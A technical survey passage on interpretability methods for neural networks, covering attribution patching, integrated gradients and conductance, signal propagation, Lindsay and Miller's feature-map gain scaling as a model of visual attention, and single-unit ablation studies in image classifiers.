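Transformers have further sources of error. *AtP* (2024) attributes many missed components to attention saturation, where attention is so concentrated on one token that its gradient is nearly zero, although a full patch would redirect it. Other components are missed because their direct effect on the output and their indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. When two large effects nearly cancel, a modest error in either can be large relative to their sum.

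The errors are fairly regular. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, report that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that many of the remaining errors on a single prompt had the same sign. They measured a sample of components exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. Image classifiers might show similar regularities, but that would have to be tested separately.

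### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual value, rather than using the slope at a single point. It then multiplies this average by the distance travelled. In the example, the average slope as h₁ goes from 0 to 2 is −1.5, so the method gives −3. This equals the logit with the unit (3) minus the logit without it (6). When only one unit moves along the ablation path, integrated gradients always gives the exact effect, up to numerical error.

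Neuron conductance applies the idea to hidden units while moving the input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from a baseline picture x′, such as a black image, and blend it gradually into the real picture x. The conductance of a hidden unit y is

Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

where F is the network's output, i runs over the pixels, and both slopes come from the blended picture x′ + α(x − x′). The first slope measures how the unit affects the output, and the second how the pixel affects the unit. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that the total for a unit equals integrated gradients on that unit, taken along the path its layer follows as the picture changes. This avoids computing the effect of every pixel on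 every unit.

Averaging gradients along the path accounts for saturation. Suppose a hidden unit computes y = 2x and the output is y capped at 1. At x = 1 the output's slope is zero, so the unit's gradient times its activation is also zero. Conductance includes the part of the path below the cap, so it attributes the full output of 1 to the unit.

However, conductance and ablation follow different paths, so they can disagree even without any approximation error. In the two-unit example, suppose the input fades so that h₁ and h₂ shrink to zero together. Then u₂ never switches on, the slopes stay at 3 and −3, and z falls from 3 to 0. Along this path, h₁ contributes +6 and h₂ contributes −3, whereas ablating h₁ alone gave it a contribution of −3. The two figures for h₁ differ because conductance measures its part in building up the logit from a blank input, while ablation measures its effect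 when the rest of its layer is already present.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with real ablations in GoogLeNet, a convolutional image classifier. On 100 ImageNet pictures, they silenced the ten filters that each method ranked highest, one at a time. The scores' correlation with the resulting fall in the top class's logit was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for activation alone. This is good evidence that reversals like the one in the example are uncommon among the filters that gradients rank highest. It is weaker evidence about filters that the gradient misses, because each method was tested only on its own top ten. They also caution that silencing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours the gradient-based score.

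Conductance was better than gradient times activation at selecting filters for small classifiers. The classifiers were trained on five filters per task, over four sets of five classes. Their average accuracy was 68.9% with filters chosen by conductance and 56.9% with those chosen by gradient times activation.

### Growth and decay in random networks

Whether a small change tends to grow or shrink with depth has a clean answer in networks with random weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied wide, fully connected networks whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer below. On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change by

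χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* ξ)²]

Here φ′ is the slope of the activation function, q* is the typical squared size of a unit's input once that size stops changing with depth, and ξ is a standard normal variable. For ReLU, the slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where changes shrink and neighbouring inputs become more alike from layer to layer. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is chaotic and small changes grow. These effects compound, so after 20 layers the squared length of a change falls to 12% of its original value with χ₁ = 0.9, but grows to 6.7 times that value with χ₁ = 1.1. The growth eventually stops because two inputs that start close together settle at a fixed level of correlation.

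Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a depth scale, the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value. In the ordered phase the scale is

ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁

which is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and becomes infinite as χ₁ approaches 1. Gradients travelling backwards obey the same factor, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. When Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of various depths on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training succeeded only if the depth was not much greater than ξ_c.

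Dropout removes the critical point. Two copies of the same input pass through different random masks, so their correlation cannot stay at 1 and the depth scale is always finite. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) derives the corresponding scale for ReLU networks with noise.

*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines "signal propagation", and that no meaningful definition would tie it to the correlation between inputs. The objection somewhat weakens broad claims about information, but it doesn't affect χ₁, which is the average growth of a small change. The more serious limitation for intervention studies is that the theory describes networks before training.

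### What training changes

Training adapts the weights to the activity that real inputs produce, so a layer can respond very differently to that activity than to a random disturbance. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) injected Gaussian noise, 10% as large as the layer's normal input, at various layers of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise faded rapidly relative to the normal activity in the layers above.

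Their explanation is that natural activity lies along directions that the weights amplify, while noise spreads evenly over all directions. Suppose a layer multiplies one of 100 directions by 3 and the other 99 by 0.3. Activity along the first direction triples, while evenly spread noise shrinks by a factor of √((9 + 99 × 0.09)/100), or about 0.42. Noise that began at 10% of the signal is then about 1.4% of it. The effect of silencing a feature map may not fade in the same way, because the missing activity was part of the signal and some of it probably lay along the amplified directions.

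Trained image classifiers also respond to sufficiently weak noise in the picture as the first-order rule predicts. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the squared output change in ResNets and EfficientNets grew with the square of the noise, until departures from linearity became significant at a noise length of around 1. *APEX* (2026) proves that when noise of strength σ is added after every rectifier, each layer's activity is the sum of a term proportional to σ that doesn't depend on the picture and a term that stays bounded. When σ is large enough, the output therefore mainly reflects the weights and the noise rather than the picture.

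In a classifier, growth also depends on where one measures it. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) analyses how a small change to the input affects the output when two classes form equal, round Gaussian clouds. For an ideal classifier, the probability is most sensitive at the boundary between the classes and about 25 times less sensitive where it reaches 0.99. The logit of the same classifier is equally sensitive everywhere if training used cross-entropy, the usual loss, but most sensitive at the boundary if training used squared error. With three or more classes, the sensitivity of the probabilities can have a minimum at the boundary.

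Recent layer-by-layer measurements come mainly from transformers. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) added small disturbances to the tokens of DINOv2, a vision transformer. Activations grow with depth in this network, so they compared the tokens' directions rather than their lengths. On average, the disturbed tokens moved back towards their original path through the layers. The final CLS token was more sensitive to disturbances injected late, when fewer layers remained to correct them. For patch tokens, the paper's text and its figure caption give opposite trends with depth, so that result is unusable as it stands.

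Such recovery is far from universal in language models. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) disturbed the input text of five models and tracked the resulting difference through the layers. By the last layer, Phi-3.5 had removed 34–60% of the initial difference and Gemma-2-9B 21–51%. Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B removed at most 5% for most kinds of disturbance, and the difference accumulated with depth. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that in a reasoning model the disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off, and then shrank near the end. Despite the strong amplification, the size of the disturbance at later layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size (a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 is linear).

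Studies also differ on how training affects the growth of a change. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured the most strongly stretched direction at each layer of Pythia models and found that training made every layer more expansive, even after allowing for the growth of the activations. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) cites work by Storm and colleagues on small fully connected networks, in which training moved the average growth rate per layer towards zero, so that changes neither grew nor shrank much. These results need not conflict, because the architectures and measures differ. A network can also strongly amplify a change in the most stretched direction, which is the worst case, while random noise fades.

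### The same change in different places

A network that generates images lets us see unusually directly how context alters a change. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. The middle layers of these networks contain many units that match objects, while the late layers deal with materials, edges and colours, roughly the reverse of the order in a classifier.

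Bau and colleagues studied a network trained to generate outdoor pictures of churches and identified 20 of the 512 units at layer 4 that together cause doors to appear. They set these units to their average values where doors appear, at one position at a time, and left the rest of the layer unchanged. This often produced a door on buildings, one that matched the wall in size, material and orientation, but the same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

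They then traced the change through the later layers. To make layers comparable, they divided the change in each feature map by that map's average magnitude. The change grew from layer to layer until it peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, it was larger when the intervention was near a building than near trees or sky. They also plotted the interventions that visibly altered the picture separately from those that did not.

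We would expect this if the later layers' slopes depend on the surrounding activity. The units set at layer 4 are the same everywhere, but the activity around them determines which later units are on and how strongly they respond. The inserted values are also large, so later units may switch on or off, as in the two-unit example. Bau and colleagues did not identify the mechanism that suppresses a door in the sky, and their trace measures only the size of the change at each layer, not which connections carry it.

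## Turning feature maps up and down at each layer

Turning up a feature map that responds strongly to dogs should make a network more likely to report a dog, if later layers use the map's activity as evidence for dogs. Lindsay and Miller tested this assumption at every convolutional layer of VGG-16. They wanted to model visual attention in the brain, which is the ability to concentrate on one location, feature or type of object and is different from the attention operation in a transformer.

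*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) reports that when an animal attends to a location, the neurons that respond to that location typically fire 20–30% more, with larger changes in later visual areas. Attending to a feature such as the colour blue has a similar effect. In Treue and Martinez-Trujillo's feature similarity gain model, attention to blue multiplies each neuron's activity by a factor above one if the neuron prefers blue and below one if it does not. The change extends across the whole visual field, not just where something blue appears.

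### Tuning values and gradient values

Lindsay and Miller turned this model into a rule for one layer of the network:

x = (1 + βf)[I]₊

Here I is the input a unit receives from the layer below, [I]₊ is that input after the rectifier, and x is the unit's new activity. The tuning value f measures how much the unit's feature map prefers the attended category, and β sets the strength of attention. The gain factor, 1 + βf, is the same at every position in a map, and β = 0 leaves the network unchanged.

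To calculate the tuning values, they ran the network on 35 photographs from each of 20 ImageNet categories, such as toasters, padlocks and garden spiders. For category c,

f_c = (r_c − r) / s

where r_c is the map's average activity on pictures of that category, r is its average over all 700 pictures, and s is the standard deviation over those pictures. Suppose a map averages 6 on toasters and 4 overall, with s = 4. Its tuning value for toasters is 0.5, so attending to toasters with β = 1 multiplies its activity by 1.5. A map with a tuning value of −0.5 would lose half its activity.

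A tuning value describes which pictures activate a map, but not how the map affects the answer. Lindsay and Miller therefore also calculated gradient values:

g_c = −(average of ∂E/∂x)

E is the network's classification error for category c, and the average is taken over pictures and all positions in the map. A positive value means that a small increase in the map's activity would reduce the error once its effect has passed through all the later layers. When Lindsay and Miller used gradient values for scaling, they divided them by the largest value in the layer, to bring them to a similar size, and used the results in place of f.

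A map's tuning value and gradient value can have opposite signs. In a network where one map responds to stripes and another to grassland, the zebra score might be 2 × stripes − grassland, because grassland without stripes usually means some other animal. The grassland map is more active on zebra photographs than on the average photograph, so its tuning value for zebras is positive. But its gradient value is negative, so turning the map up makes the network less likely to classify an image as a zebra.

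In VGG-16, the correlation between tuning and gradient values rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to about 0.5 in the late ones, which was above chance in every layer but still fairly low. Even in the last four convolutional layers, some maps strongly tuned to a category (a tuning value above 1) had weak or negative gradient values for it. A map only a few layers from the classifier can therefore be tuned to a category without helping the network recognise it, which agrees with ablation results on class selectivity.

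### Finding one object among several

Lindsay and Miller replaced VGG-16's final layer with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, one per category, and trained them on ordinary photographs. They then tested the network on two harder kinds of picture, merged images (two photographs laid transparently over each other) and array images (four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid). For each category, half the test pictures contained an object from that category. The score was the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, so guessing would give 50%. Without attention, the network scored 64.4% on merged images and 55.6% on arrays.

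Lindsay and Miller then scaled each feature map by its tuning value, one layer at a time. The benefit grew with depth and was largest at the 13th and last convolutional layer, where scaling added 18.8 percentage points on merged images and 22.8 on arrays. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried a range of strengths and used the best one for each category and layer.

Scaling by gradient values followed the same trend and reached the same peak in the final layers. But it did significantly better than scaling by tuning values in the middle of the network, at layers 5–8 for merged images and layers 5–9 for arrays. Turning up the right maps in these middle layers therefore does help with the task, but a map's preferences are a poor guide to which maps to turn up.

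The gains also depended on scaling different maps by different amounts. Multiplying every map by the same factor was not enough, and reversing the sign of every tuning value made performance worse. Lindsay and Miller compared several other versions of the rule, including ones that added to activity instead of multiplying it, or boosted the preferred maps without suppressing the rest. The original rule, which uses multiplication to both boost and suppress maps, generally worked best.

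### Hits and false alarms

A detector can find more toasters by answering "yes" more often, so Lindsay and Miller also reported true positives and false positives separately. With modest scaling at layer 13, most categories gained many true positives and only a few false positives. As β increased further, false positives rose substantially and overall performance eventually fell. Scaling at early layers changed the two rates in somewhat random directions, although moderate strengths still improved performance slightly on average.

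Signal detection theory separates a real improvement from a greater readiness to answer "yes". If TP and FP are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(TP) − Φ⁻¹(FP)

criterion c = −½[Φ⁻¹(TP) + Φ⁻¹(FP)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the detector separates pictures with the target from pictures without it, and the criterion (c) measures how strict its threshold is. For example, a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give d′ ≈ 2 and c = 0. A detector with rates of 93% and 31% has almost the same d′ but a criterion of about −0.5, so it finds more targets only because its threshold is lower.

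Lindsay and Miller point out in their reply to the paper's reviewers that a detector with a strict threshold will gain true positives before false positives if the threshold simply drops, so an early rise in true positives is weak evidence of better sensitivity. Their stronger evidence comes from lowering the threshold of the final classifiers directly, without attention. This gave a worse trade-off between true and false positives than scaling the maps at layer 13, so the scaling must have done more than shift the threshold.

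*The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Roads and Love, 2020) reports a similar trade-off with learned gains. Luo and colleagues gave each of the 512 feature maps after VGG-16's fourth convolutional block a weight of zero or more, and trained only these weights, separately for each target and attention strength. Hits and false alarms both rose with attention strength. At moderate strengths, sensitivity improved with only a moderate increase in bias for ordinary photographs, blended images and natural photographs chosen because they fool such networks. The method also did better than retraining the network's final layer.

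Luo and colleagues kept the original 1,000-way classifier, whereas Lindsay and Miller used yes-or-no classifiers. Luo and colleagues argue that yes-or-no classifiers put fewer constraints on how attention can alter the features. In a 1,000-way choice, a change that raises the score for one dog breed can also raise the scores of similar breeds. In both set-ups, attention helps at moderate strength and hurts at high strength, which makes it less likely that the pattern is a by-product of the yes-or-no task.

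### What the later layers do with the change

To find out why tuning-based scaling works poorly in early layers, Lindsay and Miller scaled the maps at layer 2, 6, 8, 10 or 12 and recorded the average activity of every map in the network. They used pictures of gratings (parallel stripes at various angles) and a scaling strength of β = 0.5.

For each map and each orientation, the researchers divided the activity with attention to that orientation by the activity without attention. They ordered these ratios from the map's most preferred orientation to its least preferred and fitted a line. If a map that prefers vertical stripes follows the feature similarity gain model, its ratio might be 1.2 for vertical stripes and 0.9 for horizontal ones, which gives a line that starts above one and slopes down.

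With tuning-based scaling, the maps in the scaled layer followed the feature similarity gain model by construction, but the pattern faded in later layers. Turning up the maps that prefer an orientation in one layer doesn't necessarily turn up the maps that prefer it in the next. With gradient-based scaling, the scaled layer showed little of this pattern, but it developed as the change passed through the network and was clear by the final layer.

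These results make brain recordings harder to interpret. If a neuroscientist finds the feature similarity pattern in one visual area, attention might be acting on that area according to its neurons' tuning, or the pattern might result from a different kind of change in an earlier area. A rival account, called feature matching, holds that attention boosts a neuron whenever the attended feature is in view, even if the neuron prefers something else. Some feature maps in VGG-16 began to behave this way one layer after tuning-based scaling. Conflicting reports about the two patterns could therefore come from recording the same process at different stages.

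In a supplementary test on ordinary photographs, Lindsay and Miller applied attention to the category shown in each picture, again using tuning values. This made many later maps that preferred the category less active. When they applied the scaling at layer 2, activity in the layer 12 maps rose about as often as it fell, whether or not the maps preferred the category.

This misalignment helps explain why scaling all layers at once did no better than scaling the best single layer. An early change can push later maps against the scaling applied to them. But Lindsay and Miller tested all-layer scaling only at a tenth of the strengths used for single layers. The reviewers objected that these strengths might not be the best and asked for the results to be removed from the paper. Lindsay and Miller moved them to the supplement and acknowledged that they had not explored the possibilities exhaustively.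 Separate strengths for each layer, or gradient values calculated for all layers together, might still do better.

They also looked for a measure of activity that would predict performance better than the feature similarity pattern does. For each layer, they averaged the activity over the pictures that the network classified as containing a given orientation, whether or not it was there. They measured whether attention turned the layer's activity towards this average. In layers 1 to 5, the new measure correlated significantly better with the change in true positives. This fits the gradient results, since the new measure depends on how the network classifies the activity and not on what each map prefers.

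### Depth or type of feature?

Late layers might have the advantage in these experiments only because the task was to find objects, which late layers represent best. Lindsay and Miller checked this with a simpler feature, orientation. They trained new classifiers to detect nine orientations and tested them on pictures of two gratings that differed in angle and colour. Without attention, the network detected vertical stripes with 92% accuracy, so they left that orientation out. Accuracy on the others averaged 60.25%.

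Tuning-based scaling again helped most in the later layers, with a peak gain of 14.4 points at layer 10, yet the maps' preferences for particular orientations were strongest in the middle layers. The benefit of scaling a layer therefore followed the agreement between tuning and gradient values more closely than it followed the strength of the layer's tuning. This agreement was negative in the early layers and increased with depth. Gradient-based scaling had a significant advantage only at layer 7.

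The agreement does not always increase with depth. When the task was to name the colour of the grating at the attended orientation, the correlation between orientation tuning and gradient values peaked in the lower layers. How well a map's tuning predicts its effect therefore depends on the task as well as the layer.

Lindsay and Miller also modelled attention to a location, by replacing f with +1 in the attended quarter of the picture and −1 elsewhere. At both layer 4 and layer 13, this improved sensitivity more than attention to an orientation did, but lowered the criterion less. They explain that scaling by orientation shifts the network's response towards the attended orientation even for stimuli that don't match it, whereas scaling by location amplifies the differences between whatever features are present there.

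The results for orientation and objects suggest that the effect of turning feature maps up or down depends on the layer's distance from the classifier. Lindsay and Miller caution that this distance is harder to define in networks with skip connections, such as ResNets. The trend with depth might therefore be weaker in ResNets and vision transformers, and it would need separate tests there.

### Comparison with the brain

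In the later layers of VGG-16, performance peaked at a strength of about β = 0.75. The average size of a tuning value was 0.38, so this changed activity by about 28.5%. Attending to a neuron's preferred direction of motion raised activity by about 7% in MT, an area of the monkey brain that specialises in motion. The two figures have different baselines, because simply doing a task already raises neural activity, whereas β = 0 in the model is probably closer to passive viewing.

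To make a fairer comparison, Lindsay and Miller matched the true-positive and false-positive rates from four human experiments to points on the model's curve. The average strength was 0.37 when people had no cue about what to look for and 0.51 when they had one, a difference of about 5% in activity. In a monkey experiment that measured both behaviour and neural activity, the model needed a change of roughly 12% to reproduce the behaviour, but activity in visual area V4 had risen by only 3.6%. Changes in other brain areas, or in how neurons' activity varies together, may explain the difference. The comparison supports little more than an order-of-magnitude check, which is how Lindsay and Miller describe it.

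A proposed experiment would test whether attention in the brain follows tuning or gradients by recording the same neurons during two tasks that share a cue. In both tasks, an animal sees gratings and attends to a particular orientation. In one, it reports whether that orientation is present, and in the other, it reports the colour of the grating that has it. If attention follows tuning, each neuron's gain should change in the same way in both tasks, because the attended orientation is the same. If attention follows gradients, the changes should differ. In VGG-16, the gradient values for the two tasks were uncorrelated or slightly anti-correlated.

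No one seems to have published this exact experiment. In *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex*, Kozyrev, Daliri and colleagues (2019) give some evidence that attention adapts to the task. They recorded 113 MT neurons in two monkeys that watched two patches of moving dots, whose directions always differed by 120°, and attended to one of them. Attentional gain peaked among neurons tuned somewhat to the side of the target's direction, rather than among those that preferred it. The responses of neurons tuned to the side change more when the target's direction changes slightly.

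This would be expected if attention boosts the neurons that best distinguish the target from a similar distractor. It does not test the gradient account, because Kozyrev and colleagues did not compare two tasks that should call for different gains under the same cue. They keep the feature similarity gain model and suppose that the monkeys directed attention slightly away from the target's direction. In the simplest version of that model, the boost declines steadily as a neuron's preference moves away from the attended feature. *Attention to visual motion suppresses neuronal and behavioral sensitivity* reports another departure from this pattern, with suppression for directions close to the attended one.

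The reviewers also asked how a brain could obtain gradients, since there is no sign that it runs backpropagation. Lindsay and Miller answer that ordinary learning might approximate gradients. If a low-level neuron regularly helps a high-level neuron fire, the feedback connection from the high-level neuron could grow stronger, and feedback would then target the cells that affect the decision. They find it harder to see how feedback could learn to target cells by their tuning. However, the network model in *Near-random connections support top-down feature-based attentional modulations in early sensory cortex* suggests that precise wiring may not be essential.

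### Separating gain from its side effects

Changing the gain in an early layer also changes what later units respond to. A unit's receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect it. If one side of the field gets more gain, the field's centre moves towards that side and the field can change size. Researchers have observed such shifts in the brain and suggested that they account for the benefits of attention.

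In *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023) separated these effects in CORnet-Z, a convolutional network whose four layers stand for successive visual areas. The task was to detect an object in a grid of four photographs when a cue gave its possible location. They multiplied the pixels by a gain that was highest at the centre of the cued photograph and faded smoothly with distance. With a peak gain of four, the network improved as much as seven human volunteers did with the cue. They then built versions of the network that each reproduced only the gain or only one of its side effects.

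The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a picture with the target scores higher than a picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Version of the network | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| No gain | 0.71 |
| Smooth gain on the pixels | 0.80 |
| Shifted receptive fields only | 0.71 |
| Changed sensitivity within receptive fields only | 0.69 |
| Changed receptive-field sizes only | 0.69 |
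| Even gain across the cued photograph | 0.78 |
| No gain on the pixels, equivalent gain at the last layer | 0.79 |
| Smooth gain on the pixels, removed at the last layer | 0.72 |

The last two rows test sufficiency and necessity, much as patching in both directions does. Fox and colleagues mapped how much the gain on the pixels amplified each position in the final layer. Multiplying the final layer of an unmodified network by this map reproduced nearly all the benefit. When they divided the final layer by the map in the network that had the gain, nearly all the benefit disappeared. A small advantage of 0.02 remained, which they attribute to the changes in receptive fields.

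The evidence that the side effects don't help is good but has limits. Two of the altered networks did slightly worse than the original, probably because the changes disturbed filters that training had fitted to one another. This damage could hide a small benefit. Fox and colleagues also matched the shifts to those caused by the fourfold gain. They acknowledge that larger shifts might help, and that shifts of the same size might help in tasks that depend on judging position.

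In this experiment, gain at the very start of the network worked well, whereas Lindsay and Miller's tuning-based scaling was weak in early layers. This is probably because gain on a location multiplies everything there by a similar factor. Convolution, rectifiers and max pooling preserve a common factor, except for the effect of constant bias terms, and Fox and colleagues found that the gain stayed about the same from layer to layer. Scaling by tuning instead changes the balance between maps, and the next layer's filters then recombine those maps.

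Gain on a location seems to help mainly by reducing the influence of the other photographs. When Fox and colleagues restricted the classifier to the part of the final layer that corresponded to the cued photograph, adding gain brought no further improvement. The gain they needed was much larger than any seen in the brain, where attention typically raises responses by 20–40%. They suggest that the brain amplifies a smaller initial gain as signals pass from one stage to the next. When they raised each unit's activity to the power 3.8 and then normalised the layer, an initial gain of 1.1 became 1.37 after one layer.

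### Networks that set their own gain

More recent models include a separate pathway that calculates the gain for each picture. In *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention* (2025), one network classifies digits while another receives the cue and multiplies the feature maps at the first network's second convolutional layer by factors that can vary across positions within a map. To attend to a particular digit, the second network must therefore analyse the whole picture to locate it, which Lindsay and Miller's rule does not require.

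*Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many layers and repeated passes. In the model, one pathway extracts features from the picture, and a second runs back from the top of the network and combines those features with information about the task. This second pathway produces attention maps that multiply the feature maps on the next pass. The first pass uses flat attention maps, so comparing early and late passes shows what the gain contributes. Salehi and colleagues trained both pathways by backpropagation to classify objects and, in some tasks, to mark out their shapes.

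In a test on photographs of celebrities, the gain changed which features the classification relied on. Most of the blonde people in the data were women, so a network could use hair colour as a shortcut for classifying a person's sex. On the first pass, the network relied on hair colour. On the second pass, the attention maps reduced the activity for hair and favoured facial features, and accuracy improved, although Salehi and colleagues had not told the network where to attend.

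They also compared the model with recordings from monkeys. In one task, the network had to follow whichever of two curves a cue had marked. Units in its first layer responded more to a curve when it was the target than when it was the distractor. The median of an index of this difference was 0.43 for these units and 0.27 for neurons in the monkeys' primary visual cortex. Among 883 units in a late layer with simple orientation preferences, attention increased the response but had no significant effect on the preferred orientation or the width of the tuning curve, as is also true of neurons in monkey V4. This similarity is partly expected because the design makes attention multiply the feature maps, but several later operations could have distorted the tuning curves and apparently did not.

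The gain in this model is part of the network's normal computation, so the later layers learned to handle it during training. VGG-16 was trained without such changes, and Lindsay and Miller imposed them afterward. Their results therefore concern how a trained classifier responds to an outside change in gain, while results from this kind of model concern what gains a network learns when it can control them.

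Salehi and colleagues predict that neurons in early and middle visual areas will keep fairly stable tuning when an animal switches between types of attention, such as following a cue to a location and searching for a feature. Stable tuning would not show whether attention follows tuning or gradients, because a neuron could prefer the same orientation in both tasks that Lindsay and Miller propose and still receive a different gain in each.

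## Silencing single feature maps

Silencing one feature map in a trained image classifier usually changes overall accuracy very little. Researchers have disagreed about what this means for selective units, which respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest. These units are the easiest to interpret, so many explanations of networks start from them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) object that such explanations often rest on the untested assumption that a unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour.

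### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average activity on all the other classes. For a feature map, they first averaged over all positions. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. A map that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit with a little evidence about every class scores low, so the researchers repeated their tests with mutual information, which does count such evidence, and the results were similar.

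Researchers set units to zero one at a time and measured the effect on the loss, which rises as the probability assigned to the correct class falls. In a small fully connected network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was only 0.095. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective maps tended to do less damage.

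Selectivity increased with depth, while removing feature maps did more damage in early layers. Pooling the layers could therefore produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if the two were unrelated within each layer, so Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer. Early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and later layers showed none.

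Another of their experiments linked reliance on single units to memorisation. They trained some networks on correctly labelled pictures and others on pictures with some or all of the labels shuffled, which a network can learn only by memorising. They then silenced more and more units in random order, a procedure known as cumulative ablation, and tracked accuracy on the training pictures. Accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. They proposed that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to disrupt what the network has learned. In the convolutional networks, they removed maps only from the last three layers, so the result may not apply to early ones.

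The link also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new pictures withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to removals and also made their maps less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, but the evidence was indirect because batch normalisation changes much else about training.

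### Damage to individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the damage to each class separately. They used AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One map in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms.

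Averaging over 365 equally common classes hides this damage. Youth hostels and bedrooms together lower the average by only (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, and small gains on other classes can cancel some of the losses.

For very selective units, the overall effect is small almost by definition. A unit with a selectivity of 1 already outputs zero on every picture outside its preferred class, so setting it to zero cannot change the network's answer on any of them. With 365 classes, removing the unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every picture in the preferred class. Morcos and colleagues measured loss, which has no such limit, but their average also gave each class only a small weight. This argument explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, because each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the average.

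Many other maps behaved like the bed map. For more than half the maps in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, silencing the map lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Silencing a map that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Silencing a single map never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

The largest of 365 falls can be large by chance, so as a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activity to a new set of random directions, set one of these to zero, and rotated the result back. Silencing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than silencing a real map. Therefore, neither picking the worst class nor removing an arbitrary dimension of the activity fully explains the class-specific damage.

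Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier finding that removing selective maps tends to do less overall damage. But the more selective a map was, the more its removal hurt the worst-hit class. To test how well selectivity predicts which class that will be, they trained a simple classifier on the maps of three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two others. It predicted the right class for 38% of maps, far above chance with 365 classes. A map's preferences are therefore a useful clue to its role, but they cannot replace ablation.

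Training also affects how much a class depends on single maps. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, which removed half of that layer's maps at each training step. Silencing one of these maps then did much less damage to any class, while maps in the layer below became more important to individual classes. Batch normalisation also reduced the class-specific damage.

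### Object detectors and the scenes that need them

Bau and colleagues first identified what each map detects and then silenced it. Their method, network dissection, marks the positions where a map's activity is in its top 1%. It compares them with the regions that a separate segmentation network labels as a given concept, such as "tree" or "snow". The score is the intersection over union:

IoU = (positions where the map is active and the concept is present) / (positions where either is true)

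Bau and colleagues labelled each map with the best match among 1,825 concepts and counted it as a detector if the IoU was at least 4%. These labels are fairly rough, since the threshold is low and the segmentation network makes many mistakes.

They applied the method to a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes. Object detectors were most common in the last convolutional layer, whose 512 maps matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the maps matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 object parts, more parts than any other layer. The training labels covered only scenes, yet one map had become an aeroplane detector. A threshold on its activity separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

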